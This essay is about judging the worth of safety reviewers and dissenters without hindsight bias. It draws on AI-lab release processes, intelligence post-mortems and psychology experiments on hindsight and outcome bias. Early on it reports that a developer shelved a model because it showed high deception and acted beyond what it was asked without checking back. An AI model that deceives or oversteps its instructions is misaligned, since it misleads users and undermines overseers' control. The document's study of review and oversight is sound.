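# Judging whether safety reviewers made a difference, without hindsight

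## What it means for a safety reviewer to have made a difference

A safety reviewer's job is to examine a plan or system for danger and advise the people who decide what to do with it. Some reviewers work inside the organisation they advise. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders, which recommends the safeguards a new AI model needs before release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. According to OpenAI, the group may advise approving a release, or it may ask for more testing or stronger protections. Other reviewers form a red team, which attacks a plan or system, or argues against it, to find its faults. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff weigh the findings of expert red teams and third-party evaluations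 when they judge whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. Outside assessors belong to separate organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) lists four: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for a team of six to work within OpenAI for four months.

Safety reviewers do not make the final decision. A dissent is a reviewer's recorded disagreement with what the decision maker intends to do. The decision maker may heed it or override it. Whether the reviewer made a difference depends on how later events compare with what would have happened without the review.

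That comparison is hard to make, because a disaster that a reviewer prevents leaves no trace. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. Because the release did not take place, nobody will find out whether it would have caused serious harm, some embarrassment, or nothing at all.

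Intelligence services have faced the same difficulty for decades. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, draws on a career as an American counterintelligence analyst. He cites John McLaughlin, a former deputy director of central intelligence, on Libya's agreement to give up its weapons of mass destruction. The public saw a diplomatic victory but not the six months of intensive intelligence work that came before it. A warning can even be self-negating if people act on it and so prevent the event that would have proved it right. Martin Herem, who took command of the Estonian Defence Forces in 2018, reportedly told his intelligence chief that failure was part of the job. If the chief raises the alarm, the army mobilises and the enemy stays at home, critics will call the alarm a mistake.

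Ignored warnings stay in a file unless somebody looks for them after a disaster.

### Accuracy, influence and value

Much of the confusion about reviewers comes from conflating accuracy, influence and value. Accuracy is whether the reviewer was right about the danger. Influence is whether the advice changed the decision. Value is whether that change improved the result. Riehle similarly distinguishes intelligence assessments that come true from those that make a difference to a decision maker. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished the quality of weather forecasts, meaning how well they match the weather that follows, from their value, meaning how much decision makers benefit from using them. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, quote Murphy as saying, "Forecasts possess no intrinsic value." They gain value by influencing their users' decisions.

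Accuracy is harder to judge than it sounds, because it depends on what a reviewer failed to flag as well as on the warnings. In 1951 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reviewed 36 of its own assessments of communist intentions. By Riehle's account, it marked 25 as proved correct, three as incorrect and eight as "not yet proved incorrect". The committee had also completely missed the Berlin Blockade of 1948 and the North Korean attack of 1950, but these didn't count against it because the tally covered only assessments it had made. Its evaluators conceded that they had sometimes worded their judgements loosely enough to leave a wide margin for error. A reviewer who writes that a release "may carry some risk" is hard to prove wrong for the same reason.

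Influence is harder to observe, since it depends on what the decision maker would have done otherwise. Riehle once delivered an analysis and, a few days later, saw an operation that was directly in line with it. The customer gave no feedback, and he will never know whether his paper influenced the operation. Agreement between advice and action is weak evidence of influence, because a decision maker who was already going to postpone a release will also postpone it after a reviewer recommends doing so.

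Written records can sometimes help show whether a reviewer made a difference. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research and development in a risk report from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR then issued an updated review that anticipated changes to the report, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version accordingly. Readers can compare the versions, but this shows at most that a document changed, and a company can rewrite a document without changing any decision about a model. The best evidence about decisions is usually in internal discussion, which outsiders seldom see. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of OpenAI's new assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages.

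An accurate warning can have little influence on decisions. In October 1990 the US National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for senior officials, predicted that Yugoslavia's federal system would cease to exist within a year and that the state would dissolve, with severe conflict between its peoples. Croatia and Slovenia declared independence the following June, and violence followed. Riehle judges the estimate well written and remarkably accurate, but finds that it had little impact on American decisions. He reports several explanations from a later study by Gregory Treverton and Renanah Miles, including that officials were preoccupied with the Soviet Union, and that two of the most senior, Brent Scowcroft and Lawrence Eagleburger, considered themselves experts on Yugoslavia and did not welcome the conclusion.

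An accurate warning has value only if some available action would reduce the loss. In this case, the analysts had also concluded that the United States and its allies could do little to preserve Yugoslav unity. If they were right about that too, the White House might not have been able to keep the country together even if it had given the warning its full attention. The warning's value would then have depended on what else officials could have done with it, such as preparing for the war.

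### The value of having a reviewer and the value of following one

A little notation keeps these ideas apart. Let a₀ be the decision that the decision maker would take without the review, and a₁ the decision that the same person takes with it. Let L(a) be the loss that follows from decision a, in money, injuries or any other unit that suits the case. The symbol E stands for the expected value: the average over all the ways things could turn out, with each one weighted by its probability. Finally, let C be the cost of the review, including the cost of any delay it causes. The value of having the reviewer is then

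E[L(a₀) − L(a₁)] − C.

Where the review leaves the decision as it was, a₀ and a₁ are the same, and so are their losses. Those cases add nothing to the average. Only the cases in which the decision changes count, which allows a second way of writing the same quantity:

P(a₀ ≠ a₁) × E[L(a₀) − L(a₁) | a₀ ≠ a₁] − C.

The first factor is the probability that the review changes the decision. The second is the mean loss avoided when it does. The vertical bar means "given that". Before costs, a reviewer who changes one decision in fifty and saves an average of 1,000 units each time is worth 20 units per decision, the same as a reviewer who changes one in five and saves an average of 100. The second factor can be negative, for example when a reviewer persuades a manager to approve a release that the manager would rightly have stopped.

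A reviewer's value depends largely on the baseline a₀. Weather services use a similar baseline. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts* measures a forecast's value by how much it saves a user compared with having only climate information, the long-run record of the weather. A forecast that July will be warmer than January is always right, but it saves users nothing because they already know this from the climate record. Similarly, a reviewer who objects only to plans that management had already decided to abandon is always right but adds no value.

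The value of following the reviewer is a different quantity. Write d for the decision that the reviewer advises. The expected loss that would be avoided by doing it, whether or not anyone does, is

E[L(a₀) − L(d)].

If management ignores a dissenter who correctly warns against a dangerous launch, the launch goes ahead exactly as it would have without the warning. In that case a₁ equals a₀, and the value of having the dissenter is zero, or slightly less once the company has paid for the review. The value of following the dissenter was still high. Someone who looks only at the value of having the reviewer might conclude that the company should save the salary, while looking only at the value of following might lead them to praise a review process that has never changed anything. The difference between the two values, minus any loss from the delay that the advice would have caused, measures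 how much the organisation loses by not listening.

Both formulas contain an expectation, and an expectation depends on what somebody knows. Suppose a launch has a 10 per cent chance of causing a loss of 100 units, and postponing it removes that risk at a cost of 5. On the information available at the time, postponing avoids an expected loss of 10, so it is worth 5 units after subtracting its cost. ECMWF gives users of forecasts the matching rule, which is to take protective action whenever the probability of the event exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss. Here that threshold is 5 per cent. Judged on the result, the advice to postpone would look like a pure loss of 5 in the nine cases out of ten where the launch would have gone well, and a saving of 95 in the other. The advice was equally good in all ten cases because it was based on the same information.

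The fair way to judge a reviewer or a decision maker is by the information available at the time. Roese and Vohs (2012) note in *Hindsight Bias* that under the law of many nations, a court may judge a defendant only on what he or she could reasonably have known when acting. Results still matter when there are many of them. Over hundreds of decisions, good and bad luck tend to average out, and a reviewer whose "10 per cent" dangers materialise half the time has been getting the probabilities wrong. A single result is much weaker evidence. It doesn't even show how much difference the advice made in that case, because nobody sees what would have happened under the other decision. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, ran a programme on such questions and had to test its methods on simulations, since nobody can re-run real history.

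### Two hundred releases

Suppose an AI developer proposes 200 releases over several years, and a safety reviewer examines every one. The reviewer passes 180, and the developer releases them all. Three of these cause a serious incident. The reviewer objects to the other 20. The developer permanently holds back 12 and releases 8 anyway, and 2 of those 8 cause a serious incident.

| Reviewer's advice | Developer's decision | Proposals | Serious incidents | No serious incident |
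|---|---|---|---|---|
| No objection | Released | 180 | 3 | 177 |
| Objection | Released anyway | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Objection | Held back | 12 | Cannot be seen | Cannot be seen |

An inquiry into the five incidents opens the file on each, and in two of them its members find a written objection that managers overrode. This finding is striking and will probably lead the inquiry's report. The members do not open the files on the six other objections that managers overrode, or on the 12 releases that the developer held back, because no incident followed in those cases.

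By the formula, the inquiry's selection is odd, because it includes only cases in which having the reviewer made no difference. In the 8 releases that went ahead over an objection, the review did not change the decision, so having the reviewer was worth nothing. The same is true of the 180 releases that drew no objection, unless the reviewer's questions led engineers to make quiet repairs along the way. Whatever the reviewer was worth to this developer came from the 12 releases held back, and perhaps from fewer, since managers might have stopped some of them anyway.

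### Where hindsight enters

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to think it was more predictable than it was. Roese and Vohs give the example of a voter who puts Barack Obama's chances of winning the presidency at about 60 per cent in August 2008, but after his victory remembers putting them at 80 per cent or higher. The same can happen to everyone the inquiry interviews. The reviewer may remember a mild reservation as a firm warning, and the manager who overrode it may remember unease they did not feel at the time. Neither has any reason to revise their memory of the six releases that went well.

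Hindsight also changes how people read old evidence. In another of Roese and Vohs's examples, a physician sees nothing wrong in an X-ray. A later X-ray shows an unmistakable tumour, and a second physician, who now knows where to look, testifies that the first should have spotted it in the earlier image. Roese and Vohs attribute much of this to sensemaking, the search for an explanation that gives events a meaning. A better explanation makes the outcome seem more inevitable. After an incident, an odd test result that was one of dozens in the developer's files looks like the clue that everybody missed. It is reasonable to use the later X-ray to treat the patient, or the incident to improve the next round of tests, but Roese and Vohs consider it a mistake to use later knowledge to judge the skill of people who did not have it.

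Studying only the releases that led to incidents would mislead the inquiry even if everyone remembered events perfectly and it read every document carefully, because it would still have only five files out of 200. From those five, one member could argue that the reviewer foresaw two incidents and was ignored both times, and another that the reviewer missed three incidents out of five. Testing either claim requires the incident rates among all releases, with and without an objection. If the reviewer had objected to every proposal, and managers had learned to ignore the objections and released everything, every incident file would contain an ignored warning. An inquiry that studied only failures would then conclude that the reviewer had predicted every incident without fail.

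## How knowing the outcome distorts judgements of earlier advice

The members of an inquiry into a failed release already know how it ended. They may sincerely try to judge the reviewer and the managers on what those people could have known at the time. Psychologists have tested for fifty years whether people can do this, and found that they mostly can't, though the size of the error depends a good deal on the task.

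### The Gurkha experiment

The research started with a 1975 paper by Fischhoff, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Students in Israel read a 150-word passage about the British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. The Gurkhas were few but brave and fought on ground that suited them, while the older British commanders were used to war on the plains. The students estimated how likely each of four endings was, including the true one, a British victory. One group of 20 read only the passage. Four other groups of 20 also read a sentence stating how the war had ended, and each group got a different ending.

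| Ending | Average probability from students who heard no ending | Average probability from students who heard that this ending had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Everyone read the same passage and was asked for probabilities "in the light of the information appearing in the passage", so the right-hand column should add up to about 100 per cent, as the middle column does. It adds up to 171 per cent because the passage seemed to each group to point towards the ending that group had heard.

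Fischhoff ran six of these sub-experiments with 547 students, adding a near-riot in Atlanta and two cases from psychotherapy. In all 24 comparisons, students who were told that an outcome had happened gave it a higher average probability than students who were told no outcome. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, and the 23.4-point rise for a British victory was the largest.

Hearing that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it, which is less than doubling the probability. For example, a probability of 25 per cent is odds of 1 to 3, and doubling those odds gives 2 to 3, or 40 per cent. The odds rose more for outcomes that had seemed less likely beforehand. This is a problem for safety inquiries, because most of the incidents they examine were improbable.

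The endings also changed how relevant students found the facts. One sentence in the passage said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who heard no ending rated its relevance at 4.3 on a seven-point scale. Those who heard that the British had won rated it at 5.8, presumably because it now seemed to explain the victory, and those who heard that the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1.

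Fischhoff then tested whether people could ignore the ending when asked. He gave 80 new students the passages with endings and told them to answer as they would have done without knowing what happened. On average, they still rated the stated ending 9.2 percentage points more likely than students who really didn't know it. Another 94 students tried to guess how people who had not heard the ending would answer, and they overestimated the likelihood those people would give it by 8.7 points. Neither figure differs reliably from the original 10.8. Among the students who tried to ignore the ending, the effect was weakest for the Gurkha war. The four groups' estimates for the endings they were given add up to only about 105 per cent, compared with more than 150 for each of the therapy cases. Fischhoff could find no reason for this except sampling error.

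### Advisers, readers and investigators

Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, applied the findings of these experiments to professional advice. His chapter, first published in 1978 and reissued by the CIA (1999), describes how three groups err in different directions: advisers who look back on their own forecasts, readers who judge what a report was worth to them, and overseers who investigate a failure.

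Advisers tend to remember their past forecasts as more accurate than they were. Before President Nixon's 1972 trips to Peking and Moscow, Fischhoff and Beyth asked students to estimate the probability of 15 possible events on each trip, such as a meeting with Mao (*I Knew It Would Happen*, 1974). After the trips, they unexpectedly asked the same students to reproduce their forecasts. When three to six months separated the two tasks, 84 per cent of students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. When the gap was only two weeks, 67 per cent did.

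Those percentages count people and don't show how far each memory moved. Fischhoff and Beyth fitted a line through the typical answers, which gives some idea of the size of the shift. On that line, people who had given an event a 20 per cent chance remembered, after it happened, having given it 61 per cent. Few events with such low forecasts happened, so this end of the line is based on little data, but the direction is clear enough. A reviewer who had put the risk of an incident at one in five could, after it happened, honestly testify that they had thought it more likely than not.

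The bias was weaker for events that students believed had not happened. Heuer reports that it grew with time for both kinds of event, but the original figures show this only for events that students believed had happened. For the others, 64 per cent of students shifted their forecasts in the expected direction after two weeks and 51 per cent after several months, which is about what chance would produce. A reviewer's memory is therefore likely to be least reliable about cases that ended badly, which are the cases that inquiries examine.

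Readers underrate what a report taught them. Heuer describes experiments in which about 320 people answered factual questions from almanacs and encyclopedias and stated how confident they were. One group then received 25 new questions with the correct answers marked, and had to respond as they would have done without the answers. They felt that they already knew what they had just learned, and claimed more knowledge than they could plausibly have had on 19 of the 25 questions in one run and 20 in another.

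This bias hurts safety reviewers because it can hide their influence. A manager who holds back a release after reading a convincing warning may soon feel that he would have held it back anyway. He then misremembers a₀, the decision he would have made without the review, as a₁, the decision he made with it, so the review seems to have made no difference. The better the reviewer explains the danger, the more obvious it may seem afterwards. Managers who are asked at budget time what the review team has changed can therefore sincerely answer "not much", even when its warnings changed their decisions.

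However, the evidence about readers may overstate the effect. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) pooled 122 studies in *The hindsight bias* and found signs that almanac questions can produce an unusually large effect. A manager weighing a report on a complicated release is doing something quite different from recalling a fact, so he may be less wrong about how much he learned from it.

Finally, overseers overestimate what people could have foreseen. Like Fischhoff's students who knew the ending, they judge with knowledge of the outcome, and Heuer concludes that they will be harsher on analysts than the evidence warrants. Knowing the outcome can change a verdict even when it shifts the estimated probability only slightly. Suppose again that a launch is worth postponing only if the risk is above 5 per cent, and that the evidence puts the risk at 3 per cent. One reviewer urges postponement,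 a second raises no objection, and the managers go ahead. On the information they have, the managers and the second reviewer are right. Then the launch fails. If knowing this doubles the odds an investigator would have given beforehand, the earlier risk now looks like nearly 6 per cent. The first reviewer then seems to have been right, the managers seem reckless, and the second reviewer seems to have missed a danger that justified postponement.

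The dissenter should lose some credit too, because spotting an obvious danger takes no special skill. But I would not count on an inquiry to take that into account, because a lone written warning looks like foresight, however little evidence its writer had.

Advisers can face severe punishment when people judge their advice in hindsight. *Looking Backward and Forward* (Bernstein et al., 2016) describes the case of Italian scientists and a former official who assessed earthquake risk in L'Aquila six days before an earthquake killed about 300 people there in 2009. In 2012 a court sentenced them to six years in prison for manslaughter. Bernstein and colleagues suspect that knowing the outcome led the court to think the group should have known more than it did. Hindsight may not explain the whole verdict, since prosecutors also accused the group of falsely reassuring residents. An appeal court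 later acquitted the scientists and cut the official's sentence.

### Marking down a decision whose odds are known

Outcome bias is judging a decision as better or worse because of how it turned out, even though the information available at the time was the same. It can make an investigator's judgement unfair even when they get the probability of the outcome right. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, separated it from hindsight bias by stating the odds to participants, which left little room to misremember or inflate them.

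In one case, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. Twenty students rated the decision from −3, for incorrect and inexcusable, to 3, for clearly correct. Their average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven such pairs, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was a success.

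This study was small, and the same students saw both versions of each case. Many recognised the case and repeated their earlier rating, which probably shrank the effect. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient made the decision, the scores were 1.76 and 0.90.

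Researchers compare such gaps across studies using d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within the groups. Aiyer and colleagues' gaps have a d of 1.10 for the physician and 0.77 for the patient. If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of 1.10 means about 86 per cent of the people who read about a success rated the decision above the average given by those who read about a failure. With no effect, the figure would be 50 per cent.

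Only 44 of the participants said that outcomes should not count when judging a decision. Even they rated the successful decision higher (d = 0.64), though the group was too small to estimate the size of the effect precisely. Most of the others thought that outcomes should count, and their average rating for the importance of the outcome was above 4 on a five-point scale. An inquiry's chair therefore can't assume that the members agree to judge decisions only on what people knew at the time, let alone that they can do so.

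Neither experiment included people who were told no outcome, so the results cannot show whether people praise decisions too much after a success or blame them too much after a failure. Both probably happen, and undeserved praise matters as much as undeserved blame to an organisation that wants to learn. If a reckless release goes well, its managers will get a good rating and nobody will review the decision.

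### Experts and officials

Students reading about strangers have little experience and nothing at stake. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested people much closer to the members of a real review panel. They asked 112 practising anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The anaesthetists did not know the purpose of the study.

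Changing the injury from temporary to permanent cut the share of "appropriate care" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change raised it by 28. In 15 of the 21 pairs, the specialists rated the care more harshly when the injury was worse. They were judging their own field, from files that described the same care. On average, nearly a third of their ratings depended on whether the injury was permanent, which the anaesthetist in the case could not have known.

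Organisations could copy this design to check their own assessors. A developer that uses a language model to grade old safety decisions, for example, could submit each file twice, in separate sessions with different endings, and compare the grades. Unlike Baron and Hershey's students, a model with no memory of the first session can't repeat its earlier answer. But it may have read about a well-known incident during training, and would then know the ending even if the file left it out. Invented cases avoid that problem. It would be worth confirming that the grades change little with the ending before anyone relies on them, since a model trained on human writing may have picked up the human habit of judging decisions by their outcomes.

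The legal evidence concerns precautions, which makes it especially relevant to safety reviewers. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, based an experiment on a case about flooding on the Buffalo River. Some participants decided whether the city should pay for bridge tenders over the coming winter. Others played jurors after a flood and decided whether the city should have paid for them. According to Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past*, 24 per cent of the first group thought the city should pay for the tenders, while 56.9 per cent of the jurors thought it should have done so.

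Some of that gap may come from the roles, since a person guarding a city's budget could weigh the same risk differently from a person facing an injured party. But the participants who looked back also gave higher estimates of the chance of a flood, so hindsight explains at least part of the gap. As the example of the 3 per cent risk shows, the gap in verdicts can be so wide because a precaution is judged either worth its cost or not, and in a close case a small shift in the estimated risk can change the verdict.

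Judges are also susceptible to hindsight bias. *Hindsight Evidence* (Wittlin, 2016) cites a study in which administrative law judges considered whether a store had detained a Black teenager because of his race. They were more likely to find against the store if he turned out to have no stolen goods on him.

### How large the bias is on average

Hindsight bias is smaller on average than in the most striking experiments. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham put its overall strength at a correlation of 0.17, which they called small. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 252 results from 95 studies and found an average d of 0.39. The two estimates are close, because with two groups of equal size a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a d of about 0.35. If people's estimates follow a bell curve, a d of 0.39 means that about 65 per cent of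 people who know an outcome give it a higher probability than the average person who doesn't.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's own experiments have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in the replication atlas of the open-science group FORRT, reports that Chen and colleagues successfully repeated one version in 2021, with 890 participants and an average d of 0.60. In that version, people try to answer as if they didn't know the outcome. FORRT's entry *On the psychology of experimental surprises* reports that the same team reproduced a 1977 experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff, with 608 participants and a d of 0.40.

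Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, repeated the same version of Fischhoff's experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no difference between those who knew the outcome and those who did not. When they pooled all the comparisons, they found a small effect (d = 0.12). They concluded that the original result is hard to replicate. The atlas lists a second failed replication, from 2024, but the two summaries are so alike that they may describe the same study.

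I would not reject the bias because one study, or perhaps two, failed to find it, given the size of the literature. The Brazilian result does weaken any claim that everyone who learns an outcome is badly misled by it. But a short passage about a remote war gives readers little reason to care and little material for an explanation, and Roese and Vohs link the bias to how good an explanation people can find. An inquiry into a serious incident spends months putting together a causal explanation, then publishes it as a narrative. I would expect the bias to be larger than average there, although nobody can test this by keeping a random half of a real inquiry's members ignorant of the outcome.

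Roese and Vohs distinguish three forms of hindsight bias: misremembering what one said, believing that the event had to happen, and believing that one could have foreseen it. Members of an inquiry who never made a forecast have none to misremember, but they may still think the event was inevitable because they read the files knowing the outcome. Checking old emails would correct the witnesses' memories but would not change the investigators' belief that the event had to happen.

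### When a bad result is fair evidence

A serious objection to treating all of this as error is that bad decisions lead to bad outcomes more often than good decisions do, so a bad outcome is some evidence of a bad decision. Wittlin, a legal scholar, argues that courts should use such evidence more often than they do. In one of her examples, a police officer shot a driver after seeing him reach into his coat. The driver had no weapon. A majority of the appeal judges thought the jury should not hear that he was unarmed, because the officer could not have known it. The dissenting judges replied that it could help a jury work out how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer's account. An unarmed man is less likely to have moved as if he were drawing a gun.

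Wittlin uses a likelihood ratio to measure how strong an outcome is as evidence about whether a decision was bad. The ratio is the probability of the outcome if the decision was bad, divided by its probability if the decision was good. Multiplying the odds that the decision was bad, as judged before the outcome, by this ratio gives the odds after it. If the ratio is 1, the outcome is no evidence about the decision.

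Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that a developer's decision to release was careless, which is odds of 1 to 3. Suppose also that 2 per cent of careful releases and 6 per cent of careless ones cause a serious incident. An incident then has a likelihood ratio of 3, which changes the odds to 3 to 3 and raises the assessor's estimate from 25 per cent to 50. If there is no incident, the ratio is 94 divided by 98, and the estimate falls only to 24 per cent. The table shows how much these changes depend on the two incident rates.

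| Incident rate after a careful decision | Incident rate after a careless decision | Chance that the decision was careless, after an incident | The same chance, after no incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 29% | 25% |
| 2% | 6% | 50% | 24% |
| 1% | 10% | 77% | 23% |

The assessor began at 25 per cent in every row. One incident should hardly change anyone's mind in the first row, where luck decides most outcomes, but it is strong evidence where care makes a tenfold difference. A single uneventful release is weak evidence in all three rows, so it does little to show that managers were right to override a dissent.

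The same arithmetic applies to a disagreement between a reviewer and a manager. Suppose the reviewer put the risk of an incident at 10 per cent, the manager put it at 1 per cent, and an assessor thought them equally likely to be right. If an incident then occurs, the assessor should be about 91 per cent confident that the reviewer was right. This assumes that both people stated a figure and that one of the two figures was correct.

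Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome can be evidence about a decision, because it helps a judge guess what the decision maker knew and the judge does not. It is most useful when decision makers have a lot of private information and a motive to hide it. Once the judge has all the information the decision maker had, the outcome adds nothing to the assessment of that decision. The students in their study knew that the operation carried an 8 per cent risk of death, so the patient's death should not have affected their ratings.

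For the same reason, outsiders may fairly give an incident more weight than an internal panel does. A journalist who has seen none of a developer's messages can reasonably treat a serious incident as a sign that something was wrong with the decision. A panel with the full file should check the file for a fault in the decision, and if it finds none, it should not blame anyone because of the incident alone.

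Even when the outcome is legitimate evidence, an assessor goes wrong by counting it twice. In the middle row, the incident properly moves the assessor from 25 to 50 per cent. The assessor then reads the file, finds the ambiguous test results alarming because of the incident, and treats them as fresh evidence. If this doubles the odds, the assessor ends at 67 per cent, which is 17 points too high.

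Some defenders of hindsight would go further and say that Fischhoff's students were only learning from what he told them. Fischhoff and Beyth concede that such learning can be reasonable. They imagine drawing balls from an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue, replacing each one after it is drawn. After two of each colour, the estimated chance of blue on the next draw is 50 per cent. If that draw is blue, a sensible person raises the estimate by an amount that depends on how likely each mixture seemed at the start. If every mixture seemed equally likely, the new estimate is 57 per cent.

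I think this defence works for some of the original results, since nobody knows the true probability of a British victory in 1814. It fails for the Nixon study, because there is a record of what each student wrote in February 1972, and learning that Nixon met Mao is no reason to remember it differently. The defence is also hard to apply to the students who were told to answer as if they did not know the ending, because that instruction ruled out using what they had learned. Those students failed at the same task an investigator faces when trying to work out how risky the last release looked to its managers.

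### What has been tried against it

Telling people about the bias does not help much. Heuer describes experimental subjects who were told about the earlier results and instructed to compensate for the bias, but could not. Stetson University's *When A Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023) recounts an experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski in which a judge explained the problem to one group of jurors at the end of the trial, with no significant difference to their verdicts. Fischhoff concluded in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) that warnings have no discernible effect.

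Asking people to ignore the outcome does little to reduce the effect of knowing it. In Fischhoff's experiments, the instruction reduced the effect from 10.8 points to 9.2, a change small enough to be chance. A promise to avoid hindsight at the start of an inquiry's report therefore gives readers almost no reason to believe that the inquiry avoided it.

The most promising exercise is to consider the opposite outcome. Heuer suggests that advisers ask, "If the opposite outcome had occurred, would I have been surprised?" An overseer should ask whether the opposite outcome would have seemed predictable from the information available at the time. After a failed release, investigators could use only documents from before the launch to write the report they would have written if it had gone well. If the documents support that report about as convincingly as the real one, the failure was not predictable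 from them. Readers of advice can ask whether they would have believed a report that reached the opposite conclusion. A manager who would have believed it did learn something from the reviewer's actual report.

Roese and Vohs give a plausible reason why this should work. They describe how people looking back focus on the outcome that occurred and a single cause for it, and overlook other ways events might have gone. They conclude that getting people to consider alternative causal explanations can reduce the bias. Fischhoff is more cautious and writes only that helping people to reconstruct past perspectives "might help". Heuer did not test his questions on anyone, although he invited readers to try them on his own chapter. This evidence is enough to justify the exercise because an inquiry can do it in an afternoon, but its members would be unwise to assume that it has removed their bias.

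Aiyer and colleagues cite Sezer and others (2016), who reduced outcome bias by drawing people's attention to the decision maker's intentions before asking for a rating. A panel could do something similar by reading and grading the managers' written reasons for a release before it looks at the incident.

Written records fully solve the problem of misremembered estimates, because a reviewer who wrote "20 per cent" on a dated page can check the figure instead of misremembering it as 61. But an investigator who knows the outcome can still find the page more alarming than it looked at the time, so the organisation also needs readers who don't know the outcome.

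## How intelligence post-mortems assign blame and credit

Intelligence services have long investigated their own failures through post-mortems, which are inquiries into what went wrong and who could have known. The findings can damage careers. But the political scientist James Wirtz notes in *The art of the intelligence autopsy* that researchers know little about how people conduct them.

### Four steps and an untested claim

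Most post-mortems follow the same four steps. The CIA's failure to foresee the Yom Kippur War of October 1973 illustrates them. Jack Davis, who ran the agency's course on intelligence successes and failures from 1983 to 1992, describes the case in an essay reprinted in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016).

Investigators begin by collecting the information that reached the analysts and the assessments they sent out. In 1973 the analysts knew that Egypt and Syria were mobilising. But on 6 October they told Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, that war was unlikely, hours after he had learned from other sources that it was under way.

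The next step is to find the signals that the analysts missed. The mobilisation is an obvious one to anyone who knows that a war followed, but the analysts had taken it for a training exercise or a defence against an Israeli attack that the Arab states feared.

Then the investigators explain the mistake. The analysts believed that Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, would not start a war he was sure to lose, and that he needed several years to rebuild his air force. Sadat's government encouraged this belief while planning to use Soviet missiles against Israeli aircraft. Ten years later, a supervisor recalled that his team had decided not to panic until they saw a particular development. When it came, they decided to wait for another, and they were still waiting when the war began.

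Finally, the investigators say what would have worked. They might recommend sounding the alarm at the first of those developments. That recommendation relies on an untested counterfactual. Investigators can check the earlier steps at least partly against documents, but no document records what would have happened under a rule that nobody was following. To test the recommendation, they would have to count how often the same development had occurred without a war, since the rule would have produced a false alarm each time. They would also have to show that Kissinger would have believed the warning and could have done something useful with it.

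Davis proposed a scorecard for assigning blame after a failure.

| Would an available method have produced a sound judgement? | Why the analysts did not use it | Who is to blame |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | They used it regularly but left it out this time | Analysts |
| Yes | Competing bureaucratic priorities kept it out of regular use | Managers |
| Yes | Political reasons | Leaders |
| No | No such method existed | History |

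The scorecard is fairer than blaming whoever wrote the last report, but every row depends on the counterfactual in the first column, so an inquiry that assumes a good method must have existed will never blame history.

According to Davis, countless post-mortems conclude that better collection, broader expertise and more rigorous evaluation of evidence would have made a difference. But the CIA already had the expertise when it failed to foresee the Iranian revolution. Its senior political analyst on Iran had covered the country for more than twenty years, had visited it several times and spoke Farsi. In August 1978, five months before the Shah lost power, he said that Iran was not in a revolutionary or even a "pre-revolutionary" situation. Davis suspects that experts can be slower than others to notice a break with the past, because they have more to unlearn. If he is right, an inquiry that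 recommends more expertise could make the next surprise worse.

### The inquiry into Iran

Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, the Shah of Iran, was a close ally of the United States until a revolution led by Ayatollah Khomeini overthrew him in early 1979. The CIA was slow to see the danger. In *Why Intelligence Fails*, Jervis (2010) says that Robert Bowie, the head of the agency's analysis centre, asked him to find out why. Jervis was a political scientist who had written about how governments misperceive each other. Bowie paired him with John Devlin, a senior analyst who was about to retire and so had little to fear from offending people.

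The two men had only to explain why the centre had been slow to recognise that the Shah was in serious trouble. They covered the period from mid-1977, when minor unrest began, to early November 1978, when the American government became alarmed. They read the cables from the embassy, the consulates and the CIA station, compared them with the finished assessments, and interviewed analysts and managers. Bowie told Jervis to judge the analysis by the information the analysts had, and to say less about the quality of that information. American policy was outside his remit.

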